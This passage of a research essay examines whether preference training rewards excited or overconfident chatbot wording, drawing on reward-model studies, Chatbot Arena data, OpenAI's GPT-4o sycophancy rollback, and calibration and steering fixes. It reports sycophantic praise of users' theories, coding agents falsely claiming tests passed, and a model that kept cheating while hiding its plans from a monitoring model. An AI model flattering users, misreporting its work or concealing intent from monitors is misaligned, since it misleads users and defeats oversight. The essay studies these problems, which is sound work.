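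The new results should raise our estimate of what AI can discover, but they are much weaker evidence that a user's theory is right when a chatbot praises it. In the first section's example, 10 of 1,000 theories were real breakthroughs, and about 2.5% of the theories the chatbot praised were real. If 50 were real and the chatbot praised real and false theories at the same rates as before, that share would rise to about 12%.

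### Checks a user can run

A fresh conversation removes the earlier praise from the text the model continues. But some products carry details over from previous chats, as ChatGPT did when Brooks was using it, so turning memory off or using a different company's model is safer.

The description of the idea should be neutral, leaving out who had it, how long it took and how another chatbot responded to it. Gemini gave Brooks opposite assessments depending on how he asked. BrokenMath suggests asking whether the claim is true before asking for a proof or a business plan. A user can also ask for the best case against the idea in one chat and the best case for it in another. If both arguments sound equally confident, neither should count for much until someone has checked its steps.

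These checks take little effort, but they still rely on a model's opinion, and two models can make the same mistake. An outside test is much stronger, particularly if the user writes down beforehand what result would show that the idea is wrong. If a user claims to have broken encryption, for example, someone else can encrypt a short message and keep the key secret. A working method will recover the message, and the chance of guessing a 1,024-bit key is negligible. The expert who sent Brooks puzzles was offering this kind of test.

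A user can test a supposedly faster algorithm by running it against the best existing program on published problems, on a computer the user controls, and having a programmer confirm that the code does what the chatbot claims. For a theorem, a proof checker such as Lean can check a formal proof, but someone competent still needs to confirm that the formal statement matches the original claim, since a model can produce a valid proof of something easier. An expert is also more likely to respond to a request to check one precise statement than to a broad theory about the nature of numbers.

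## Does preference training reward excited wording?

Preference training probably favors enthusiastic answers slightly, and it clearly penalizes answers that express doubt. Researchers don't appear to have tested discovery markers such as "Found it!" separately, so it is unknown whether training rewards them.

Preference training could teach a language model to use excited wording in four steps: readers like an excited answer, they choose it over a calmer one, a reward model learns from their choices, and the language model learns to write what the reward model scores highly. Researchers have studied each step, but mostly with hedges, certainty markers or general tone rather than excitement specifically.

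### A style bonus in the preference formula

Developers usually assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a reader picks one over the other. Splitting the score into quality and style gives:

P(A preferred) = sigmoid(quality difference + β × style difference)

The quality difference is how much better answer A seems to the reader than answer B. The style difference is how much more A has of some feature, such as enthusiasm, and β is how much readers value that feature. The sigmoid function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), turns the total difference into a probability, and a total of zero gives 50%.

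In a hypothetical example, a wrong answer scores 0.5 lower on quality than a right one but gets a 0.8 bonus for excited wording. This puts it 0.3 ahead overall, so it wins 57% of comparisons instead of the 38% it would win without the bonus.

| How much worse the wrong answer seems | Wins without the bonus | Wins with a bonus of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 12% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 57% |
| 0 (the reader can't tell) | 50% | 69% |

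The bonus decides the most comparisons when readers can't judge quality for themselves, as Allan Brooks couldn't with his theory of numbers.

Preference labels record only which answer won, so a reward model trained on them can learn raters' preference for excited wording along with their preference for quality. The language model can then raise its score by solving more problems or by sounding more excited, and sounding excited is easier. If excited wording raises the scores of right and wrong answers equally, training could make it more common in both, increasing its hit rate and false-alarm rate together. Excited wording would then be a much weaker sign that an answer is right.

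### How readers react

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right after seeing the question, the answer and the model's explanation. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which is the probability the model assigned to its answer.

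The researchers measured two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in an answer and the model's own. The discrimination gap, according to UC Irvine's (2025) summary of the work, is the difference in how well people and models can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A model may have useful information about which of its answers are unreliable without conveying it to the reader.

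People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. The choice of questions may account for some of this. The researchers picked questions spread across the range of model confidence, and the three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) got only 50% to 63% of them right. A reader used to better performance would have guessed too high for that reason alone.

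In a second experiment, the explanations came in three lengths and opened with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. People's trust varied with the wording, and they trusted longer explanations more even when the answers were no more accurate. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed. This shows that certainty markers and hedges can inform readers if they reflect the model's confidence, but the experiment didn't test excited wording.

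Misplaced certainty can also do lasting harm. Zhou and colleagues had people play 50 rounds of a trivia game with an AI assistant. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing for choosing to look the answer up. When the assistant expressed certainty in every right answer and hedged every wrong one, players made the correct choice 97% of the time.

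In another version, the assistant gave five wrong answers with certainty markers during the first 20 rounds. Players chose correctly 76% of the time in the unreliable rounds, and only 86% of the time once the wording was reliable again. When the five misleading answers were instead correct but hedged, players later recovered to 98%. Preference labels can't capture this delayed harm, because a person labeling a single pair of answers never experiences it.

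The nearest evidence on excitement comes from messages between people. Yin, Appel and Wakslak, in *Nice to meet you.(!) Gendered norms in punctuation usage*, studied how exclamation marks affect people's impressions of a writer. Nautilus' *Your Exclamation Points Speak Volumes!* (2025) describes experiments with thousands of participants and reports that people saw messages with exclamation marks as warmer and more enthusiastic, but less analytical and less powerful. Their overall impression was more positive.

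People may not judge chatbots the way they judge other people, and these experiments don't test whether they do. If they do, an exclamation mark might help an answer about a birthday party and hurt one about a proof. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review with no new data, mentions a 2025 study in which readers preferred less human-like output in many settings. We therefore can't assume that readers reward a model for sounding like an excited person.

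### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where users enter a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by fitting a version of the preference formula to the votes, using each model's overall strength in place of quality. LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the site, added terms for style so that a model wouldn't rank higher just for writing long or heavily formatted answers. For length, it divided the difference between the two answers by their combined length, so a 20-token difference counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

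*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues (April 2025), also examined emojis and tone. They counted the emojis and had Gemini 2.0 Flash sort each chatbot's replies into one of five tone categories, ignoring what the user wrote and how cheerful the subject was. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic, excited, highly encouraging or very cheerful, while "neutral" meant calm, factual and objective. The top category includes general warmth as well as excitement, and an answer could fall into it without announcing a discovery.

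The table shows their fitted coefficients. A positive coefficient means that voters tended to favour the feature, after controlling for the other features and the strength of the two models.

| Feature | With length and formatting included | Tone and emojis only |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
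| Very negative | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Emoji count | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Answer length | 0.2381 | not included |

Voters favoured positive tones and disfavoured neutral ones, but emojis didn't help. The tone coefficients were much smaller than the one for length, and "very positive" had about the same coefficient as headings (0.0290). The "very positive" coefficient fell by about a third when the analysis included length and formatting, which suggests that very positive answers also tended to be longer or more heavily formatted.

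In Chen and colleagues' raw results, very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes, but the coefficients suggest a much smaller effect. If each tone category is coded as yes or no, the coefficients for "very positive" and "neutral" differ by about 0.054, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to about 51%. This conversion is rough because the scale of the tone variables isn't clear. Much of the raw advantage may come from other differences, such as stronger models being more cheerful.

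Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, in 54% of votes. The researchers suspect this comes from requests such as "Roast me", where an insult is the right response. Because their labels cover the whole conversation, the researchers can't distinguish an answer that fits a playful request from one that adds unwanted excitement.

A more serious limitation for questions of reliability is that the analysis adjusts for a model's overall strength but has no information on whether a particular answer was right. A cheerful answer might have won because of its tone even though it was wrong, or because it was correct. The researchers warn that positive tone and answer quality could be linked.

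After adjustment for style and tone, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. Willison (2025) quotes a statement from Arena that the Llama version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena then added the version that Meta had released to the public. The statement doesn't describe how Meta customised the model, but it is consistent with a developer pursuing votes and producing a more emotional model as a result.

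Caoui (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, which treats Arena votes from 2024 and 2025 as consumer choices. Users preferred positive answers to neutral ones and strongly disliked negative or tentative ones. Answers from OpenAI's and Google's models became more assertive over time, while Anthropic's stayed about the same.

Caoui also estimated what made chatbots more valuable to users between July 2024 and July 2025. Better core abilities, such as reasoning, accounted for 71% of the gain in value for coding. For practical advice, 44% to 47% of the gain came from features such as tone, readability and formatting. Developers therefore have a stronger incentive to work on tone for users seeking advice than for users who code.

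### Do reward models like confidence or dislike doubt?

An early test of a reward model found no bonus for confident wording. Zhou and colleagues used an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score short responses to questions about capital cities. Plain statements averaged 4.03 points, statements with certainty markers 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the gap between plain and hedged statements would mean that the plain one wins more than 99% of the time.

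In the preference data behind the reward model, certainty markers appeared in 2.72% of the texts that people had chosen and 2.95% of those they had rejected. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. People therefore didn't favour certainty markers, and their bias against hedges was slight. If the reward model learned its large penalty for hedges from these labels, it greatly exaggerated that bias.

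This result is from 2023 and covers one old reward model, but newer ones show the same pattern. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader of a standard ranking. They held that a good reward model should score a plain right answer highest, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer lowest.

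All five models broke the last rule, usually scoring a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before the right answer, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. Training a language model on these scores would reward it for dropping hedges, even justified ones.

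Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, studied confidence scores rather than wording. They took pairs of answers from a test set for reward models and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" or "Confidence: 2" to each answer. When two copies of an answer differed only in this line, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher number, whether the answer was good or bad.

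The paper calls this a bias towards high confidence, but the result could equally come from a penalty on low confidence, because the identical answers always carried either a high or a low confidence score. Zhou's scores for plain statements suggest that the penalty matters more, although confidence expressed in words may work differently from confidence expressed as a number.

A penalty on doubt would remove "perhaps" from a model's writing and leave a plain statement, while a reward for excitement would add "Found it!" to an answer that was already plain. Researchers could tell the two apart by having a reward model score several versions of the same right and wrong answers, including a plain version and versions with a discovery marker, a certainty marker or a hedge. This test would take little compute, because the reward model only has to score existing text. It would give evidence of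 a reward for excitement only if the version with the discovery marker outscored the plain one.

### Flattery and other style biases

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing praise in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They studied five features that reward models may overvalue: length, lists, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. In their example of sycophancy, a user asks about the benefits of exercise, and the answer calls the question insightful and the way exercise fits with good health "truly amazing". This wording is excited, but it also flatters the user and agrees with them.

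For each feature, the researchers had a language model rewrite an answer to strengthen that feature and keep the rest the same, then rewrite the result to remove the feature. Both versions were rewritten so that the side effects of rewriting would cancel out. People compared 100 pairs for each feature, with three votes per pair. Four reward models and three chatbots (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) judged the same kinds of pairs.

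Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. People slightly disliked the features on average (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a reward model tended to give them higher scores (+0.36). Vagueness and jargon caused the most disagreement.

The results for sycophancy were different. The reward models chose the sycophantic answer slightly less often than people did, but the chatbot judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who uses a chatbot judge instead of human raters, as DeepSeek did for R1, could therefore introduce a bias toward flattery that human raters wouldn't have introduced.

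### Attempts to repair reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with many new training examples. They took pairs in which neither answer had an unwanted feature such as jargon or flattery, added the feature to the rejected answer, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the original winner.

After training, the reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. Nearly all of the improvement was on vagueness and jargon. On sycophancy, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the reward models already chose sycophantic answers less often than people did and training widened the gap. This was a failure if the aim is to match human choices, but it may be an improvement if people's own taste for flattery is part of the problem.

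Leng and colleagues proposed two repairs. In one, they gave the reward model high-confidence and low-confidence copies of each answer and trained it to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during training:

adjusted reward = reward + 2 × (reward − running average) × (stated confidence − 0.5)

The reward is the score for the answer without its confidence statement, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. Suppose an answer scores 1 point below the running average and has a stated confidence of 90%. The adjustment is 2 × (−1) × 0.4, which lowers the score by another 0.8 points. If the stated confidence were 10%, the adjustment would raise the score by 0.8 points.

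Compared with ordinary preference training, both repairs reduced calibration error and kept accuracy about the same or improved it. In the best-known of the six tests, grade-school maths, the first repair cut one model's calibration error by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. Neither repair needs an answer key, which makes them easy to use. But without one, they treat an answer as good if people chose it or the reward model scored it highly, so they can still reward confidence in an appealing wrong answer.

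A similar adjustment could in principle use a measure of excited wording in place of stated confidence. Leng and colleagues didn't try this, and its success would depend on how well the reward model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

Fein and colleagues changed the reward model's internal activity instead of its training. When a reward model reads an answer, it represents the answer internally as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists over many hedged answers and over the same answers without the hedge. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p that stands for hedging. They then removed that direction before the model calculated its score:

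h(new) = h − α(p · h)p

Here p · h measures how strongly the answer's representation points in the hedging direction, and α sets how much of that component to remove. An α of 1 removes all of it.

The method reduced the penalty on hedges in all five reward models, and average accuracy on a broad test stayed at 70.1%. The repaired models also seemed to score hedges sensibly. They still scored the plain version higher when they could identify the right answer, and scored the hedged version higher when they couldn't.

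The effect on stated confidence depended on the model. The researchers measured the correlation between the confidence level a reward model preferred and whether its chosen answer was right. Removing the bias at full strength raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another that had started out better calibrated. Full removal had apparently deleted useful information along with the bias. Half-strength removal did no harm in the second model.

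The method failed on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer unaided and added a message in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The models then favored the user's answer 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a single direction couldn't reduce this without also making the models less likely to favor the user's answer when it was right. Agreement with correct users and with mistaken ones seems to overlap inside these models.

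A short excited phrase like "Found it!" might be as easy to remove as a hedge. Praise for a user's idea is probably more like sycophancy, because whether it's appropriate depends on the idea. Nobody has tried the fixes for hedging or sycophancy on discovery markers, so this is a guess from similar cases.

Correcting a bias in a reward model can also create the opposite bias. Fein and colleagues found that an older reward model favoured long answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had trained them to avoid this, penalised length. The newer models sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one.

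### How reasoning sways model judges

Developers also use language models to judge whether answers are correct, and a well-written explanation can mislead these judges. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) compares models' judgments of answers with and without their reasoning traces. The study didn't measure excited wording, but its results show how much the text around an answer can affect a model's judgment of it.

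On one set of 500 factual questions, only 23.2% of the answers from a small model, Qwen3-8B, were right. The table, calculated from the published rates, shows how four judges did. The likelihood ratio is the share of right answers a judge accepted divided by the share of wrong answers it accepted.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Likelihood ratio, answer only | Likelihood ratio, with reasoning |
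|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 3.2 | 7.4 |

After reading the reasoning, the weakest judge accepted almost every answer, so its approval was very weak evidence that an answer was right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became a better judge because it found errors in the reasoning, but it also rejected about 44% of the right answers, up from 9%.

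In one example, Qwen3-8B had to name the woman in the video for a Green Day song. In its trace, the model suggested the wrong person, wrote "Let me make sure", and then wrote "Yes" and repeated the claim. It used the wording of a check but added no new evidence. Weak judges accepted the answer.

Every judge, including the strong ones, accepted more answers when given reasoning from DeepSeek-V3.1, a more capable model, than when given no reasoning. Tu and colleagues suspect that even this model's wrong answers came with reasoning that looked plausible and well organised.

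They also tested fluency by inserting four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. The answer stayed the same, but putting the statements at the start of the trace cut GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 48.6% to 18.4%, while putting them at the end cut it only to 39.2%. The judges may have been reacting to the irrelevance rather than the loss of fluency, but neither affected whether the answer was right.

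### Effects on the trained model

A biased reward model matters only if the language model learns the bias. Zhou and colleagues compared versions of GPT-3 from successive stages of training. The base model and the version fine-tuned on instructions used more hedges than certainty markers, and the version with preference training did the reverse. Llama 2 changed in the same way. Since neither the raters nor the reward model favoured certainty markers over plain statements, the penalty on hedges alone could have caused this reversal.

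Leng and colleagues found the same tendency in stated confidence when they asked models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. The ratings covered a wide range before preference training and clustered near the top afterwards.

In their review, Wu and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Juzek and Ward, who identified 21 words that language models overuse in scientific abstracts. Comparisons between models suggested that preference training was a plausible cause, but an exploratory experiment with human readers didn't settle how the overuse arose. The review also covers research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that answers matching the user's stated view often received higher ratings. Optimising for those ratings sometimes made models less truthful.

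Enthusiastic wording has sources besides preference training. Fine-tuning on warm answers can produce it directly, and models learn many of the words in their reasoning traces from training data.

Most of this evidence comes from old models, and developers now test for some of these problems. According to Wu and colleagues, Anthropic's automated audit scores sycophancy, including excessive praise that the user didn't ask for, from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.77. These scores come from Anthropic's own simulated conversations and don't measure how often the models overpraise real users' ideas.

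### The GPT-4o rollback

The clearest public example of user feedback changing a model's tone comes from OpenAI. On 24 April 2025, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. By Sunday 27 April, it recognized that the new version was too eager to please. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

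OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that went wrong. The company trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and also changed memory and how recent the training data was. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

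OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new signal came from user feedback, which sometimes favours agreeable answers, so it probably made the problem worse. In the formula's terms, the update increased β for agreeableness and gave less weight to quality. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and called the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

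OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The model did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy yet and trusted the users' response. That response was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. If users like flattery, both will favour a flattering model.

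OpenAI's account is credible because it admits a mistake, but it isn't an experiment. The company called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report results for the same update without the thumbs-up signal. Besides enthusiasm, the behaviour included validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions, so we can't tell how much the update increased excited wording in particular.

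OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to delay a release, even when users like the new version. However, the excessive praise continued in Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT, which began after OpenAI restored the old version.

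## Should models be trained to suppress unearned excitement?

A developer who wants to stop a model from announcing discoveries it hasn't made has three options. A blanket ban removes all excited wording. A check-first rule allows "Found it!" only after a check has supported the claim. Calibration training leaves the tone alone and teaches the model to state accurately how likely it is to be right.

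Calibration training has the best evidence. A check-first rule also looks sensible for final answers, while a blanket ban has the weakest support, especially in reasoning traces. No published experiment appears to have compared the three approaches on discovery markers, so most of the argument relies on studies of certainty, hedging, warmth and flattery.

### When excitement pays

Suppose that excited wording adds a benefit b when an answer is right, perhaps because the user can skip a second look. When the answer is wrong, the same wording adds a cost c, because the user is more likely to act on the mistake. If the answer has a probability p of being right, then:

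expected gain from excitement = p × b − (1 − p) × c

Suppose a model gains b points for expressing excitement about a right answer and loses c points for expressing it about a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, expressing excitement gains points on average only when p is greater than c/(b + c). With b = 1 and c = 4, the threshold is 4/5, or 80%. Expressing excitement about an answer with a 60% chance of being right loses 1 point on average (0.6 − 1.6), while doing so with a 95% chance gains 0.75 (0.95 − 0.2).

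A developer could use b as a reward and c as a penalty in training. A model that could estimate p would then score best by writing "Found it!" only when p is above the threshold. Excitement can be informative and still lose points overall. The "sparing" model in the first section was right in 300 of its 380 excited answers (79%), so with b = 1 and c = 4, its excitement would lose 20 points (300 − 4 × 80).

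If raters pay b for excitement whether or not the answer is right, the gain is always b and constant excitement is the best strategy. Most raters probably fall somewhere in between. If they catch a share d of the wrong excited answers and reward the others as if they were right, excitement pays when:

p > 1 − b ÷ [d × (b + c)]

| Share of errors that raters catch | Excitement pays when the chance of being right is above |
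|---|---|
| 100% | 80% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 20% or less | 0% (it always pays) |

Raters who miss four out of five errors would therefore teach a model to express excitement about everything, even if the penalty were four times the reward. To restore the 80% threshold without better raters, the developer would have to raise the penalty from 4 to 24.

Scoring excitement against correctness also rewards unearned excitement on easy tasks. If a model is right on 95% of them, expressing excitement raises its expected score on every one, including those where it checked nothing. That excitement wouldn't help a reader find the wrong 5%. Developers enforcing a check-first rule therefore have to examine what the model did before the announcement. For coding agents, they can use the same kind of action records that Smyth and colleagues and Yang and colleagues used to find false reports, but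 a conversation about the nature of pi leaves no such record.

### Written rules on tone

The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In the formula, this ranking makes b and c positive for confident wording but does not set their sizes. If the five outcomes were equally far apart, b would equal c, and confident wording would be the better choice whenever the answer was more than 50% likely to be right. Under the document, models were also supposed to be more cautious when an error could do serious harm, which amounts to raising c.

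In the same version, OpenAI treated too little enthusiasm as a fault. In a sample conversation about encryption, it approved of an answer that began "That's the clever part!" It marked down one answer for giving the facts in a dry tone and another for calling the method "honestly mind‑boggling". The approved answer expresses enthusiasm about the subject without claiming that the model has found or solved anything. A rule against unearned excitement could allow such wording.

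OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026, after smaller updates in December 2025 and August 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The new version drops most of the detailed rules on style. In it, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI asks for truthfulness about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". The word "does" matters for coding agents because it covers false reports that tests passed. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the "Be curious" section was removed, though some of its content remains. He thinks it was a mistake to treat curiosity as a matter of style.

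Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution*, dated 21 January 2026, as crucial to training its Claude models. The constitution sets a stricter standard of honesty than everyday manners. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, quotes its statement that Claude "should not even tell white lies of this kind", which refers to people claiming to love a gift they dislike. Praising a theory as a breakthrough to please its inventor would break that rule. Amanda Askell, one of the constitution's lead authors, made a similar point about flattery in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), where she described telling people things that are hard to hear as a way of caring for them.

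Developers also give models a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before each conversation. In the prompt it published for Claude 4 in May 2025, Anthropic told the model not to open a response by calling a question or idea great, fascinating or profound. It added, "It skips the flattery and responds directly." This blanket ban changes the model's wording but gives it no new information about whether an answer is right.

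There is little evidence on how well such rules work. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update contradicted the company's own written rules, and the October 2025 Model Spec stated that OpenAI's released models did not yet fully follow it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list several changes of tone in 2026, including a February update that made responses "more measured and grounded in tone" and a March update that reduced both "caveats" and "overly declarative phrasing". Reducing caveats may have offset the benefit of reducing declarative phrasing, since caveats are often more informative.

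Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects the company's announcements, reports that on 29 October 2026 OpenAI also made GPT-6 less flattering for people on its free and cheapest plans. The main GPT-6 model on its Plus and Pro plans did not change. OpenAI could test whether less flattery goes with fewer errors by giving both versions the same questions. The notes on these updates report no measurements of accuracy or calibration.

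### Rewards for accurate confidence

Calibration training has better evidence behind it. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models state a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer, and trained them with this reward:

reward = correct − (stated confidence − correct)²

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of error in probability forecasts. At 60% confidence, a right answer scores 0.84 and a wrong one scores -0.36. At 100% confidence, the scores are 1 and -1.

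Under this reward, a model earns the most on average by honestly stating how likely its answer is to be right. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.20 and stating 0% earns nothing. An honest model whose answer has probability p of being right earns p² on average, so it also gains by finding answers that are more likely to be right.

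A model also earns more reward by telling its strong answers from its weak ones. Suppose half of its answers have a 95% chance of being right and the other half have a 25% chance. If it stated 60% for every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated and earn an average of 0.36, but it would earn 0.48 by stating 95% and 25% where they apply.

A logarithmic penalty also rewards honest probabilities, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that it has no upper limit, so a model can sometimes score higher by answering wrongly on purpose. If an answer has a 50% chance of being right and the model reports that confidence, it earns 0.5 on average for correctness and loses about 0.69 to the penalty, for a total of −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score 0. The Brier score never exceeds 1, so it doesn't create this incentive.

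Damani and colleagues found that their method substantially improved calibration and kept accuracy high, both on the kinds of questions used in training and on other kinds. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correctness, made calibration worse. Their method also outperformed separate programs trained to assign confidence to finished answers.

These results concern stated probabilities, and the reward has no term for tone, so "Eureka!" and "Probably" score the same when both come with 60% confidence. It is also unclear how much the method changes a model's underlying confidence. A model could keep the same internal probabilities and learn to report them better, or learn to assess its answers differently. Comparing its internal activity before and after training might distinguish the two.

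The method needs an answer key, unlike the reward-model repairs in the previous section. Maths problems and code with tests have one, but a user's new theory of numbers does not. A model trained on questions with known answers might carry the habit over to open questions, but results on other question sets don't establish that it would.

Models also need to give readers their calibrated estimates. The October 2025 Model Spec told models to avoid percentages by default and to use phrases such as "I think" or "It might be". Readers vary widely in how they interpret such phrases, so replacing 60% with "I think" loses much of the benefit of the training. A percentage would be more useful when the user has to decide whether to run another test.

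### Changes to internal activity

Developers can also alter the internal activity from which a model produces its words. In 2025, Runjin Chen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues published a method based on what they called persona vectors. They had a model answer the same questions under instructions to show a trait and under instructions to avoid it. They averaged the model's internal activity in each condition and subtracted one average from the other, which gave a direction v for the trait. Adding or subtracting that direction while the model writes strengthens or weakens the trait:

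h(new) = h + αv

Here h is the model's internal activity, and a negative α weakens the trait. Fein and colleagues repaired reward models with a similar operation, but this one acts on the model that writes the answers.

The main experiments covered evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts) in two small open models. Subtracting a direction reduced the trait, but strong doses also lowered scores on a test of general knowledge. Adding the unwanted direction during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards limited the trait with less damage to the model's abilities. Because the direction was already present, the training pushed the model less towards the trait.

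Reducing sycophancy can change what a model claims as well as how it sounds. However, the researchers scored how strongly answers displayed each trait, not whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy. A model can write "Found it!" either before or after a successful test, so a direction for excitement built by contrasting excited and calm answers would probably weaken both earned and unearned excitement. Fein and colleagues similarly couldn't separate agreement with correct users from agreement with mistaken ones.

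Another reason for caution is that suppressing a model's enthusiasm may make it harsher. In 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues found that strengthening patterns for positive emotions such as "happy" and "loving" made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more sycophantic, while weakening them made it harsher. They also found that post-training had reduced intense patterns such as "enthusiastic" and increased others such as "reflective" and "gloomy", so developers may already be dampening excitement without a policy on it.

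| Method | Effect on wording | Effect on underlying confidence | Measured results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules used in training | Can change tone and claims | Unknown | No figures for excited wording |
| System prompts | Change it directly | No direct effect | No figures for excited wording |
| Calibration rewards | Change stated confidence, not tone | Unclear | Better calibration, accuracy maintained |
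| Persona vectors | Can change tone and claims | Not measured | Less sycophancy, but strong doses reduced general knowledge |
| Emotion patterns | Can change tone, but behaviour can also change without it | Not measured | Changes in sycophancy, harshness and cheating |

### Arguments for and against suppression

The best argument for suppression is that excited wording with no connection to accuracy gives readers a false reason to trust the output. In the trivia game run by Zhou and colleagues, a few confidently worded errors led players to make worse decisions even after the wording became reliable again. That experiment used certainty markers, but praise such as "This is a breakthrough" could do similar harm. A calmer style also seems to have little downside, since training on cold rewrites did little or no harm to accuracy in the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues.

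A weaker argument for suppression is that it might keep a model checking for longer. Models tend to keep their early answers, and coding agents report success too soon, but no study has shown that writing "Found it!" makes either problem worse.

A flat tone can hide the same overconfidence. This is a serious objection to a blanket ban, and the evidence supports it. Zhou's readers relied on plain statements nearly as often as on ones with certainty markers, so changing "Found it! The bug is in the parser" to "The bug is in the parser" would probably do little to make users more careful. In the emotion experiments, strengthening the "desperate" pattern sometimes increased cheating while the text stayed calm. To be useful, a calmer answer would also have to mention that the diagnosis is a guess or that nobody has run the test.

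A ban would also remove any real signal in the excitement. Readers of the "sparing" model from the first section could no longer tell its stronger answers from its weaker ones, though nothing would be lost with the "no signal" model. Researchers haven't measured which case is closer for discovery markers, but a developer could find out before imposing a ban by comparing repeated answers to the same questions. If the excitement is informative because a test passed, the model can report the test instead.

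Training on reasoning traces carries a different risk. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that sometimes cheated on coding tasks and wrote its plans to do so in its reasoning trace. They penalised it when a second model spotted such a plan. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped writing down its intention. Penalising "Found it!" in a trace could similarly teach a model to settle on an answer early without announcing it, which would make the habit harder to detect.

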